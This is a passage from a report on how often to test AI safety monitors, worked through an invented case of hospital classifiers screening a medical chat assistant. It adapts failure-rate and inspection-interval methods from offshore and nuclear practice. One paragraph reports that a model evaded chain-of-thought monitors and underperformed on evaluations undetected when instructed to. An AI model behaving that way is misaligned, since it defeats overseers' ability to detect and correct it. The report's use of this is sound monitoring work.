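With about 1,560 test messages a year, a hospital could also run a check of 30 messages every week or 120 every four weeks. The larger check needs its own pass mark, which is six misses in the table.

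| | 30 weekly, up to 2 misses | 30 weekly, up to 3 misses | 120 every four weeks, up to 6 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False failures per check at 98% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False failures a year in 20 hospitals | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that one check catches a fall to 90% | 59% | 35% | 96% |
| Mean delay after a fall to 90% | 1.2 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| Mean delay after a fall to 80% | 0.5 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 2.0 weeks |

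The weekly check with two allowed misses finds a fall to 90% a week sooner than the four-weekly check, but it produces about 20 more false failures a year. Allowing a third miss removes nearly all of those extra false failures, but the weekly check then finds a fall to 90% no sooner than the four-weekly check. It still finds a fall to 80% about three times as fast. The four-weekly check takes about ten days longer to find that fall, and in that time each affected hospital would miss two more unsafe messages.

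Small weekly checks are therefore better for a hospital that mainly fears sudden, large failures, such as a broken data feed. But passing one proves little, since a classifier at the 90% limit passes the stricter version 41% of the time. A hospital that must show on a given date that its classifier meets the limit needs the larger check or a sequential test across the weekly results.

### Where the first failure rate can come from

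All these intervals depend on the failure rate λ, and a new monitor has no history from which to estimate it. The unprotected share of time is proportional to λ, so if a hospital assumes 0.5 failures a year and the true rate is 1 a year, the 29-day interval will leave it unprotected 4% of the time rather than 2%.

The oil and gas industry can start from databases of equipment failures. In *A new approach for follow-up of safety instrumented systems (SIS)*, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) use an initial rate of 0.8 undetected dangerous failures per million hours for smoke detectors, or about 0.007 a year. At that rate, the 2% limit would allow nearly six years between tests. The rate assumed for the hospitals is about 70 times as high, so an interval based on hardware failure rates could be far too long for a classifier.

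Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, describes how to combine such a database figure with an estimate from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer supplies only a rate, without the failures behind it, the analyst decides how many observed failures it is worth. Vatn suggests two to four, since makers of reliable equipment are unlikely to have seen many more. The analyst then uses a cautious value that the true rate has about a 70% chance of staying below. For n failures in t years of operation, it is roughly

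cautious λ = (n + 0.3√n) / t

No comparable database seems to exist for AI monitors, but the second half of the method still works. Suppose the classifier's supplier reports 0.5 silent failures a year, and the hospital treats this as three failures in six years. The cautious estimate of the rate is (3 + 0.52)/6 = 0.59 a year, which shortens the interval from 29 days to 25. However, the supplier has a reason to quote a low figure and knows only about failures that somebody found.

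The hospitals can also build up a rate from the events that might cause a failure:

| Event | Times a year | Assumed chance of a silent failure | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release of the chat assistant | 4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Change to the classifier's settings | 6 | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Change to a data feed | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Total | 13 | | 0.50 |

The percentages are guesses, but staff can debate each one separately and count the events from change logs. If these events account for nearly all the expected failures, the hospital should also test after each event.

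A trial period provides only limited evidence for setting the first interval. If all 20 hospitals ran the classifier for three months with frequent, thorough checks and found no failures, they would have five years of combined experience. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on λ would be 3/5, or 0.6 a year, which would not rule out the assumed rate. The evidence would be even weaker if failures tended to hit all the hospitals at once.

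Without a usable rate, staff can still rank their checks by risk. *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac using risk matrix (RM) analysis* ranked six checks on a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner. The manufacturer recommended doing all six monthly, but the risk ratings led to one weekly check, two every three weeks, one monthly and two every two months. These ratings show which checks deserve more attention, but staff can't use them to estimate how much unprotected time a hospital will have.

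Whatever the source, the first λ is provisional, and the hospital should replace it as operating records accumulate.

### Intervals in laws and guidance

Official guidance on AI often leaves the interval to the operator. For example, the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires government agencies to "test periodically after deployment" and monitor drift against metrics they defined beforehand, but it doesn't specify a number of days or cases between tests.

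The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* recommends that British police forces retrain and re-test their tools at "regular intervals", with the frequency and extent of testing in proportion to the risk. It also advises forces to set thresholds that trigger human review and a re-test. This is more useful than "periodically" alone, but a force would still have to decide whether a high-risk tool needs a test every week or every year.

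Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared existing frameworks for AI incidents and found no standardized monitoring requirements. They propose recalibrating detection thresholds and alert triggers at set intervals, "e.g., monthly/quarterly", and after major changes. They cite no source for those intervals, and recalibrating an alert is different from testing how many dangerous cases a monitor catches. None of the three texts sets an interval for a performance check.

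Older fields do set fixed intervals. US laboratories run daily controls, and the NRC's draft guide for perimeter alarms calls for weekly walk tests and six-monthly performance tests. A fixed interval is easier for an inspector to enforce, but it can fit the risk badly. Westgard QC's *Chronic Questions on QC Frequency* objects that the US rule accepts one check a day whether a laboratory has 20 samples or 10,000. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* goes further and classes a frequency as unacceptable if it ignores the method's performance, the importance of the test or the urgency of the result.

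Sidhu and colleagues also propose that organizations set a target for the mean time to detection, in proportion to the risk. An operator can use the delay formula to turn this target into an interval without knowing the failure rate. To detect a fall to 90% within two weeks on average, the hospitals could run the 89-message check every 25 days or the 30-message check with two allowed misses every 11 days.

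## Changing the interval from operating records

The hospitals' 29-day interval depends on a guess of 0.5 silent failures per hospital a year. After a year or two of checks, the hospitals can replace the guess with a count of the failures they found. The Norwegian offshore industry has a written method for doing this that suits groups of similar monitors. The calculation is short, but it is easy to miscount the failures.

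### The records an operator needs

| Record | Example from one hospital | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time in service and messages handled | 23 months, 1.15 million messages | Staff can't turn a number of failures into a rate |
| Checks planned and checks done | 24 planned, 22 done | A skipped check looks like a clean one |
| Each silent failure and how it came to light | One found by a check, one reported by a nurse | Nobody can tell which failures the checks overlook |
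| Cause of each failure | New release of the chat assistant | One cause that struck five hospitals looks like five unrelated failures |
| Changes to the classifier, its settings and its data | New version in month 14 | Old results describe a system that no longer exists |

*Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) recommends similar records for the equipment that detects fires and shuts down offshore platforms. Maintenance staff should describe each failure in detail, including how it was found and, if possible, what caused it. They should also report failures that appear during normal operation or a real emergency. A separate log covers periods when somebody has overridden a safety function. For the hospitals, that would mean any time the assistant ran without its classifier.

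Collecting these records takes work. In 2023, Ottermo reported in *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector* that offshore companies still needed considerable manual effort to extract the data from various systems and interpret it. A hospital that keeps a single log from the first day avoids most of that effort.

Suppose the 20 hospitals find eight silent failures in two years, all with separate causes. That is eight failures in 40 hospital-years, or 0.2 a year. Poor records could distort this figure in several ways:

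- If five hospitals never ran their checks, only 30 hospital-years count, and the rate is 0.27.
- If the checks can reveal only 70% of silent failures and nothing else brought the rest to light, about 11 failures really occurred, and the rate is 0.29.
- If a data feed breaks for a week and recovers before the next check, the failure leaves no trace in the results.
- If staff count every failed check as a silent failure, the rate looks too high. With monthly checks of 89 messages and four allowed misses, working classifiers would fail about 16 times in two years by chance. Adding the eight real failures gives 24, or 0.6 a year.

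Hauge and Lundteigen also allow operators to leave out an initial "burn-in" phase, when installation errors cause extra failures. The hospitals should fix the length of that phase beforehand, or they will be tempted to extend it to cover the worst month. If equipment is new or redesigned, only the period since the change counts. If all 20 hospitals had replaced their classifier after 18 months, they would have 10 hospital-years of relevant experience instead of 40.

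### The observed failure rate and its 90% interval

The steps below follow the guidelines that Hauge and Lundteigen wrote in 2008 for SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The 2008 text gives the derivation, but SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates it and a 2021 edition, and is the version for offshore operators to use today. The 2023 guideline still includes methods for updating failure rates and optimizing test intervals.

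For x silent failures in a total of T years of service, the observed rate is x/T. The 90% interval around it runs from

χ²(5%, 2x) / 2T to χ²(95%, 2x + 2) / 2T

where χ²(p, k) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability p. Any spreadsheet program can calculate it. At the lower limit, x or more failures would occur only 5% of the time. At the upper limit, x or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For the hospitals, the limits are 7.96/80 and 28.87/80, or about 0.10 and 0.36 failures a year.

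Hauge and Lundteigen's main example is a plant with 800 smoke detectors. The designers assumed a rate of 0.8 failures per million hours, which would mean about 11 failures in two years, but staff found two. The observed rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45.

Operators can use their own data alone once the upper limit is no more than about three times the observed rate. As a shortcut, Hauge and Lundteigen multiply the hours of service by the number of failures and require a result above 3 million. This suits equipment that fails about once in a million hours, but it fails for the hospitals because the ratio of the upper limit to the observed rate depends only on the number of failures. The hospitals' eight failures in 350,400 hours give only 2.8 million, although their upper limit is just 1.8 times the observed rate. *Updating the failure rates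 and test intervals in the operational phase* (Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2009) requires at least two recorded failures, a simpler condition that works for both the equipment and the hospitals.

### When to double or halve the interval

Offshore companies usually test equipment in batches, often during planned shutdowns, so in practice they tend to change an interval by a factor of two. Hauge and Lundteigen set two conditions for each direction:

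- An operator may consider doubling the interval if the observed rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole 90% interval lies below the assumed rate.
- An operator must halve the interval if the observed rate is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole 90% interval lies above the assumed rate.

The smoke detectors easily meet the conditions for doubling. If the designers' rate were right, only about 1 in 1,000 such periods would have two or fewer failures.

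The 20 hospitals also qualify. Their observed rate of 0.2 is below 0.25, half the assumed rate, and their upper limit of 0.36 is below the assumed rate of 0.5. They may therefore consider doubling the interval between checks from 29 days to 58. But ten failures instead of eight would have ruled this out, and so would either of the corrected rates, 0.27 for the skipped checks and 0.29 for the limited coverage.

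The rule has a low risk of lengthening the interval by mistake but is slow to shorten it. These are its results for 20 hospitals after two years, if all failures are independent and the records are complete:

| True failures per hospital a year | Expected failures in two years | Rule allows doubling | Rule changes nothing | Rule requires halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 72% | 28% | under 0.1% |
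| 0.25 | 10 | 46% | 54% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 (as assumed) | 20 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 40 | under 0.1% | 54% | 46% |

In the last row, the hospitals are unprotected for twice as long as they accepted, yet the rule leaves the interval unchanged in more than half of cases. A hospital can reasonably require strong evidence before testing less often, but it shouldn't need equally strong evidence before testing more often.

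A single hospital can rarely justify fewer checks from its own record. For T years with no failures, Hauge and Lundteigen use a one-sided 90% upper limit of 2.30/T on the failure rate. After two years without a failure, a hospital's limit is 1.15 failures a year, more than twice the assumed rate, so it can't lengthen its interval. It would need about 4.6 years without a failure, and by then the chat assistant would have had about 18 new releases.

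Twenty hospitals have the opposite problem. Together they accumulate 4.6 clean years in less than three months, so they would meet the condition before the assistant had gone through one typical release cycle. If the assumed rate were right, they would meet it by luck one time in ten. Hauge and Lundteigen recalculate failure rates about every third year, which prevents changing the interval too soon. The hospitals could require at least one full calendar year of records before changing the interval, however many of them share the data.

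The method also assumes that the original interval was exactly right for the assumed failure rate. For cases where it wasn't, *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020) adds a comparison of the unprotected share of time estimated from experience with the share the operator allows. At 0.2 failures a year, the hospitals are unprotected 0.8% of the time with the 29-day interval and would be unprotected 1.6% of the time with a 58-day interval, which is within their 2% limit. At the upper limit of 0.36 failures a year, the 58-day interval would leave them unprotected 2.9% of the time, so they could meet the conditions for doubling the interval and still exceed 2%.

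### Blending the first estimate with experience

A plant with 35 valves has much less data than one with 800 smoke detectors. For such cases, Hauge and Lundteigen combine the design estimate λ with experience by treating the estimate as if it were earlier operating data. The operator also chooses a more cautious value, λc. The gap between the two shows how uncertain the first estimate is:

α = λ / (λc − λ)²

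γ = αλ

updated rate = (γ + x) / (α + T)

The design estimate then counts as γ failures in α years. If the operator has no better figure, λc is 2λ, so γ = 1 and α = 1/λ. The hospitals' guess of 0.5 a year therefore counts as one failure in two years. With eight failures in 40 hospital-years, the updated rate is 9/42, or 0.21 a year. The guess hardly affects the result because it counts for only two years, against 40 from the hospitals' own records.

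Hauge and Lundteigen set a minimum of 0.5 failures per million hours for λc, because a very optimistic design estimate could otherwise outweigh the operating data. With an estimate of 0.01 per million hours, the operating data would carry equal weight only after about 10,000 years of combined service.

The new interval is the old one multiplied by λ and divided by the updated rate. The operator then applies several limits:

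1. The new interval may be at most double and at least half the original one.
2. It may not exceed 36 months, the longest time between planned shutdowns on the Norwegian continental shelf.
3. It must be 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months, and the operator rounds toward the original interval.
4. A full doubling or halving also has to meet the conditions based on the 90% interval. If it doesn't, the operator moves one step back toward the original.

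The 35 valves vent gas in an emergency, and staff test them every 12 months. At the design rate of 2.9 failures per million hours, staff would expect 2.7 failures in three years. They found one, so the updated rate is 1.6 per million hours, and the formula gives a test interval of 22 months, which the operator rounds down to 18. With no failures, the formula would give 43 months. The first limit would reduce that to 24 months, and the one-sided interval would confirm the 24-month test interval because its upper limit of 2.5 failures per million hours is below the design rate.

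The hospitals can't copy the permitted intervals, because doubling a one-month interval gives two months, which would round back down to one. They need finer steps, such as four, six and eight weeks. The 36-month maximum comes from shutdown schedules, so it isn't relevant to a classifier either. Three months would be more sensible, since the assistant has four new releases a year.

Chance affects this version of the method more. Even if the design rate for the valves were correct, one or no failures would occur in three years about 25% of the time. After one clean year, a single hospital's updated rate is (1 + 0)/(2 + 1), or 0.33 a year, and its interval grows from about four weeks to six. But a hospital whose true rate is 0.5 has a clean year 61% of the time, so most hospitals at that rate would get a longer interval without being any safer than assumed.

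The cautious estimate that Vatn recommends for the first interval reduces the damage. With the guess weighted as one failure in two years, it would have given the single hospital an interval of 22 days at the start and 34 days after a year without failures. For all 20 hospitals, with their eight failures, it gives 62 days, which still supports doubling the interval.

### Old data, repaired causes and rising failure rates

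Hauge and Lundteigen count all failures since observation began, unless the equipment has changed. Vatn instead multiplies the old failures and the old operating time by 0.9 at each update, so that their influence fades. (The 2024 version prints 0.0 instead of 0.9 for the failures. This would erase past failures while keeping the time in which they occurred, and Vatn's 2006 version has 0.9 for both.)

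Old data lose weight faster when the operator updates more often. With an update every three years, a result keeps more than half its weight for almost 20 years. That may suit a valve, but a classifier can change several times in a year. If the hospitals update quarterly, the same factor halves a result's weight in about a year and a half.

Vatn also gives less weight to failures whose cause the operator has since dealt with. A failure counts as 0.75 if the remedy should have some effect on its cause, and as 0.5 if the effect should be significant. This is reasonable because a cause that no longer exists shouldn't affect the next interval, but staff could use the lower weights to get the interval they want. Suppose the hospitals had found ten failures, too many to double the interval, and four came from changed thresholds. If they lock the thresholds and count those four at half weight, the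 total drops to eight and doubling becomes possible. The decision would then depend on someone's opinion of how well the lock works. It is safer to count all ten at full weight until the lock has been in place for a year.

An average can also hide a rising failure rate. Vatn suggests plotting the cumulative number of failures against time, so that a rising rate appears as an upward curve. If the hospitals had two failures in the first year and six in the second, the average would still be 0.2. Even with a constant failure rate, six or more of the eight failures would occur in the second year about 14% of the time, so this pattern is a reason to postpone the longer interval but not proof that the rate has risen.

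Inspectors of offshore platforms face the same issue with fatigue cracks. *Safety and Inspection Planning of Older Installations* points out that Bayesian updating usually keeps lengthening the interval as inspections find no cracks, while an aging platform should be inspected more often. An AI monitor doesn't wear out like steel, but the messages it screens can become less and less like those it learned from. A long clean record gives little information about a change that has only just begun.

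The method assumes that all monitors in a group share one failure rate. If they do, four of the eight failures would occur at a single hospital among the 20 less than 1% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a cluster. That hospital should keep its 29-day interval, or move to a shorter one, while staff find out what is different there.

### Deciding whether a longer interval is worth it

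An operator who is allowed to double the interval doesn't have to do so. At 0.2 failures a year, going from 29 to 58 days would save the hospitals about six sets of 89 messages a year, or roughly 90 hours of pharmacists' time, and halve the number of false failures. If a typical fault lowers the detection rate from 98% to 60%, the classifiers would also miss about 29 more unsafe messages a year across the 20 hospitals. Managers would differ on whether to accept this, but they should see both the hours saved and the additional missed messages before deciding.

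Hauge and Lundteigen insist that nobody change an interval based on the calculation alone. They ask whether the tests could have revealed every kind of failure, why the supplier recommends a particular interval, and whether a longer one could cause problems, such as deposits building up in a valve that stays open. If the classifier were checked less often, more checks would each cover several changes, which would make it harder to find the cause of a failed check.

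They also separate random failures from those with an identifiable common cause, such as several pressure transmitters calibrated with the same error. For the latter, they recommend finding and removing the cause instead of testing more often. Hauge and colleagues found in industry projects that such shared failures deserved more attention than they were getting.

The original failure rate and interval remain the reference after a change. If the hospitals move to 58 days and then find 16 failures in the next two years, their total is 24 in 80 hospital-years, or 0.3 a year. That rate no longer justifies the doubled interval, so they go back to 29 days. Because the reference stays the same, another two good years wouldn't justify doubling the interval again, to 116 days.

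### The NRC's table for snubbers

US nuclear plants adjust some inspection intervals by a simpler rule, which uses only the number of defects found in the latest inspection. It covers visual inspections of snubbers, the pipe shock absorbers that Commonwealth Edison tested at LaSalle. NRC's *Alternative Requirements for Snubber Visual Inspection Intervals and Corrective Actions* (1990) gives these rules for a group of 100:

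| Unacceptable snubbers found | Change to the interval | Next interval, if the last was 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Double it, up to 48 months | 36 months |
| 1 | Keep it | 18 months |
| 2 | Shorten it by one-ninth | 16 months |
| 3 | Shorten it by two-ninths | 14 months |
| 4 or more | Shorten it by one-third | 12 months |

An earlier inspection schedule ignored how many snubbers a plant had. According to *Development of alternate visual examination requirements for dynamic restraints (snubbers)*, a plant that found eight or more inoperable snubbers had to inspect again in as little as a month, which meant frequent shutdowns at plants with many snubbers. Eight is a poor result among 100 snubbers but a good one among 1,000. Some plants were spending heavily and exposing workers to unnecessary radiation, so the NRC sponsored a study at Brookhaven National Laboratory that produced a new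 statistical plan. A plant with 1,000 snubbers or more may now find as many as 29 unacceptable ones and still double the interval, and it must shorten the interval by the full amount only if it finds 109 or more. NRC's *Snubber Visual Inspection Interval* (1992) shows the same limits in one plant's rules.

Larger groups are allowed a higher share of defects because luck affects their results less. A group of 1,000 can double its interval with 2.9% defective, but a group of 100 can do so only if none are defective.

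The hospitals can also use the share of checks that find a faulty classifier. A fault lasts half an interval on average before a check finds it, so their 2% limit on unprotected time corresponds to finding a fault in about 4% of checks. That would be about 19 of the 480 monthly checks they ran over two years, and they found faults in eight.

Several details of the NRC rule are worth copying. Plants must decide and document before an inspection whether they will judge accessible and inaccessible snubbers together or separately, so they can't choose the more favorable grouping afterward. The hospitals should likewise decide and document beforehand whether to pool their results. A plant may reclassify a rejected snubber as acceptable only if staff have found and fixed the cause of the rejection and the snubber passes a functional test in the condition they found it in. For the classifier, this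 would mean running a larger check before any engineer changes the threshold. The table governs only the visual inspection, and functional tests on a test stand continue on their own schedule. Similarly, a run of clean operability checks shouldn't lengthen the interval between performance checks.

The table's main weakness is its strong sensitivity to a single result. If each of 100 snubbers independently has a 1% chance of being unacceptable at every inspection, the plant will double its interval after 37% of inspections, keep it after another 37% and shorten it after 26%, although the snubbers' reliability has not changed.

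The rule is dangerous for very small groups. With one snubber, a clean inspection doubles the interval and a defect cuts it to two-thirds of its length. If a single hospital followed this rule with its classifier, the interval would grow until the doublings and cuts balanced, which happens when only 37% of checks are clean. At 0.5 silent failures a year, the interval would settle at around two years, and the hospital would be unprotected more than a third of the time. The NRC's 48-month maximum is too long to prevent this.

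### Staircase rules and accelerated testing

Laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments also adjust intervals step by step. An international guide, ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, describes a "staircase" method in which the laboratory extends the interval if an instrument is still well within its permitted error and shortens it otherwise. In another of the guide's methods, the laboratory counts hours of use instead of calendar time, much as the hospitals can count messages.

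The staircase works better for instruments than for classifiers because a calibration measures the error itself. If a scale has drifted by a third of its permitted error, the laboratory can see the drift before the scale exceeds its limit. A check with two misses in 89 messages is much less precise. The 90% interval for the detection rate runs from 93% to 99.6%, so the hospital can't tell whether the classifier has drifted most of the way to its 90% limit or not at all. The hospital would have to combine several checks before it could use a good score to justify lengthening the time between checks. It would also get no warning of a sudden failure.

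Shortening the interval after failures can cause more failures. US nuclear plants once had to test their emergency diesel generators more often as failures accumulated. But frequent fast starts wore the engines, so the extra tests could cause some of the failures they were supposed to find. In 1994, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed plants to drop the accelerated schedule if they monitored and maintained the generators' reliability through a maintenance program.

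Testing a classifier more often doesn't wear it out, but it does produce more false failures. Suppose a hospital switches to weekly checks after any failed check and returns to the normal interval after ten passes in a row. Even with the 89-message check, a classifier that still detects 98% has more than a one in four chance of failing again before it completes the ten, which restarts the count. The hospital would do better to investigate the first failure properly and shorten the interval only if its records show that silent failures have become more frequent.

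## Re-testing after a change, a warning sign or a failed check

A pass applies to one version of a monitor, with one set of settings, watching one kind of traffic. When somebody changes any of these, the hospital can't rely on the last pass. Staff usually know the date of such a change, so they can test that day rather than leave a possible fault in service until the next scheduled check.

### Changes that void the last pass

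The NRC draft guide for perimeter alarms calls for the full performance test after any repair, however small. That is manageable for a fence sensor, but each of the invented hospitals expects about 13 changes a year. They can save work by basing the size of each re-test on how many scores the change could affect.

| Change | Why the last pass no longer holds | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the classifier | Any message may get a different score | 89 new messages with up to four misses, and a new count of false alarms |
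| New prompt, if the classifier is a language model | Any score may change, even after a small edit | Same as for a new version |
| New threshold | Scores stay the same, but some messages are now on the other side of the threshold | Apply the new threshold to the stored scores from the last check |
| New group of patients | The last test set had few or none of their messages | 89 messages from the new group alone |
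| New version of the chat assistant | The assistant may word its mistakes differently | 89 messages based on the new version's own mistakes |
| New server or data format | Nothing should change, but something might | Repeat an old set of messages and compare every score |

A threshold change needs the least work because the hospital can reuse the scores from the last check. Suppose the classifier missed two of 89 messages at that check, and three more scored between the old threshold and a new, higher one. At the new threshold, it would miss five and fail. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the detection rate, so the hospital only needs to recheck false alarms against their limit. But if engineers used those same 89 messages to choose the threshold, the hospital needs new messages for the check.

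The hospitals can gather extra evidence about a new version of the classifier by running it silently beside the old one for a week. The 20 hospitals produce about 184 unsafe messages a week. The old version flags about 180 of these, and staff already judge its flags. If the new version detects only 80% of unsafe messages, it will miss more than 30 of those 180. The hospitals still need the 89-message check, because this comparison can't find unsafe messages that both versions miss.

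Some monitors keep learning in service, so they change every day and a pass soon goes out of date. Dolin and colleagues point out that regulators require reproducible versions of medical software, and that a model which updates itself can follow random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. A hospital that wants its check results to apply to the version in use should freeze the classifier between releases.

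Like the Spanish messages, a new group of patients, such as those in a new children's ward, needs its own test because an overall pass can hide a serious weakness in a small group.

Operators don't always know that something has changed. The College of Policing tells police forces to watch for suppliers' upgrades that could affect performance, and participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of each release. To catch unannounced changes, the hospitals can also send the same ten old messages through the classifier every night and compare the scores.

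### A new version of the system being watched

A monitor can become less effective when the model it watches changes, even if the monitor itself stays the same. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Because the findings come largely from tests with such instructions, they don't measure how often the model would evade monitoring in normal use.

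A new release of the hospitals' assistant can make mistakes that the classifier doesn't recognize, even though the assistant isn't trying to evade anything. Old test messages won't reveal this, because they contain the old assistant's mistakes, which the classifier already handles. The pharmacists need unsafe messages from the new release, but these are rare. At the usual rate of 40 in 50,000, it would take about 111,000 ordinary messages to produce 89. It is faster to ask the new release difficult new questions, along with ones that earlier versions got wrong, and collect the unsafe answers before any patient uses it.

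All 20 hospitals can share these messages if they use the same release and the same classifier. Testing four releases a year then takes 356 messages, or about 59 hours of pharmacists' time for the whole group. Each hospital should still send a few of the messages through its own live system, since a shared test can't reveal a local fault. A full check after a release can replace the next scheduled one if the hospital restarts the interval from that day.

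### Warning signs between checks

Between checks, staff can watch the number of flags, the share of flags that reviewers override, and the messages themselves. None of these directly measures the detection rate, and some kinds of failure barely affect them.

A drop in the detection rate from 98% to 80% removes only about seven of a hospital's 539 flags a month. It also raises the share that reviewers override from 92.8% to 94.0%, which is within normal variation.

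The number of flags is a much better sign of a changed threshold. If somebody raises the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 500 a month to 300, the weekly count drops from about 115 to 69. The count would rarely fall below 94 in a normal week, so staff could notice the change within days.

Overrides are harder to interpret because they depend on the reviewers as well as the classifier. If the share of flags overridden rises, the classifier may be producing more false alarms, or tired staff may be dismissing flags without reading them. A hospital can tell which by having a second pharmacist judge some of the dismissed flags without seeing the first decision. If the second pharmacist finds unsafe messages among them, the hospital needs to address how staff review flags before it turns to the classifier.

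Even a fairly good warning sign produces many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of weeks when the classifier is faulty and in 10% of weeks when it works. With the classifier faulty 2% of the time, 1,000 weeks would look like this:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier faulty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Classifier works | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 11% of the warning signs would come from a real fault. A sensible response is a small check of 30 new messages that allows two misses, which catches a fall to 80% about 96% of the time. The messages should reflect whatever has changed. For example, if patients have begun asking about a new weight-loss drug, many of the 30 should be about that drug.

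A week without warning signs isn't a reason to skip a scheduled check, since eight of the 20 faulty weeks in the table had none.

### Changed data and lost performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that a change in the data and a loss of performance are different questions and need separate hypothesis tests. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of cases at launch and now, and M₀ and M₁ the model's performance on them. The test for changed data is

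H₀: p₀ = p₁ against H₁: p₀ ≠ p₁

and the test for lost performance is

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest fall the operator will accept. For the hospitals, that is eight percentage points. In each test, the operator rejects H₀ only if the data would be unlikely under it.

They propose testing for a change in the data first. If the test finds one, the operator tests for lost performance, and if performance has dropped, looks for the groups of patients it affects. They distinguish three kinds of change:

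- In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the right answers doesn't. More elderly patients might start using the assistant.
- In label shift, the share of dangerous cases changes, but cases of each kind look the same as before. The assistant might make its usual mistakes twice as often.
- In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. A regulator might lower the maximum dose of a painkiller, so that advice which was safe last month is now unsafe.

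The order saves work only when the operator can detect the change without knowing the right answers. Comparing the messages alone would show no change after the painkiller decision, even though the classifier had begun to miss unsafe advice. Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift needs true labels, which makes it much more expensive.

With a lot of traffic, a statistical test can also detect changes that hardly matter. If the share of messages in Spanish rises from 10% to 10.5% between two months with 50,000 messages each, the p-value is about 0.01. The change is probably real but too small to affect the detection rate much. The hospital should decide beforehand how large a shift justifies a re-test.

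*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* compared three methods of detecting changed data on real medical images, using a natural change, the appearance of COVID-19 in X-rays, as well as artificial ones. In these tests, monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect changed data, and how well drift detection worked depended heavily on sample size and patient features.

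That finding is a reason to track both, but an operator also needs to know how often a change in the data comes with a drop in performance. The hospitals could measure this by recording every warning sign and the result of the check that followed. After a few years, they could redo the table of faulty and working weeks using their own counts instead of assumptions.

Performance tests need labels, which are scarce. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, concludes that performance-based methods therefore suit scheduled audits better than real-time monitoring. To manage with fewer labels, Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing which cases experts label, using methods that keep the test's error rate valid while making a real change easier to detect. They also suggest concentrating on cases where the model is uncertain, since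 it often performs worst there. A third option is to substitute an outcome that is known sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90.

The hospitals could run several differently trained classifiers on the same traffic and have pharmacists judge the messages on which the classifiers disagree. This would find some misses with little reading, but it would overlook unsafe messages that every classifier confidently scores as safe. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that substitute labels can be noisy and become less accurate over time.

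The paper sets out a position and lists much of this as open problems, so it isn't evidence that the whole procedure works in a hospital. It also covers only predictive models, which include the hospital classifier but not the assistant it monitors.

Few makers of medical AI appear to plan for any of this. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some makers may have unpublished plans.

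### Protecting patients after a failed check

One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected." Nuclear sites have to decide this in advance. The federal rules quoted in the NRC draft guide require a substitute measure to provide the same level of protection as the equipment it replaces. For a perimeter sensor, NRC staff interpret this as a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence, the same target as for the sensor itself. For sites with the most sensitive nuclear material, the staff also recommend preparing substitutes for foreseeable failures ahead of time.

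The hospitals have several possible substitutes:

- **Switching the assistant off** removes the danger from its messages, but patients will turn to someone else. The College of Policing advises police forces to work out how stopping an AI tool would affect other systems. Here, the nurses' phone line might need more staff.
- **Blocking medication questions** keeps the rest of the service running, but the block needs its own test, because patients may describe a pill without naming it.
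- **Going back to the previous classifier** is quick and works if the new version caused the failure. It won't help if a new release of the assistant did.
- **Having pharmacists read every message first** would take about 27 hours of reading a day in one hospital. They might also miss too much, as the airport screeners did in covert tests.

Any substitute that still lets medication advice through should pass the 89-message check before the hospital needs it. Staff should then switch to it as soon as the classifier fails a check, without waiting to find out whether the failure was due to chance. With quarterly checks, chance alone would cause only about three failures a year across the 20 hospitals, so few switches would be unnecessary.

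### Confirming the failure without another chance to pass

Staff should next find out whether the check itself went wrong. They should confirm that each seeded message reached the live classifier and that the classifier returned a score. They should also have the labels rechecked for both flagged and missed messages. They can also resend the missed messages. If the classifier now flags them, a temporary fault may have caused the misses. The check still counts as failed, because real messages passed through at the same time.

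Staff shouldn't send 89 different messages and accept the better of the two results, because a second attempt gives a bad classifier another chance to pass.

The number of misses also helps staff judge how likely it is that a failure is false. When a classifier that still detects 98% fails the 89-message check, it misses only five or six messages in 94% of cases. It would miss eight or more in about one of every 2,300 checks. With eight misses, staff can be nearly certain that something has changed. With five, they should still treat the failure as real, but it wouldn't be surprising if an investigation found nothing.

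### Reviewing the messages since the last pass

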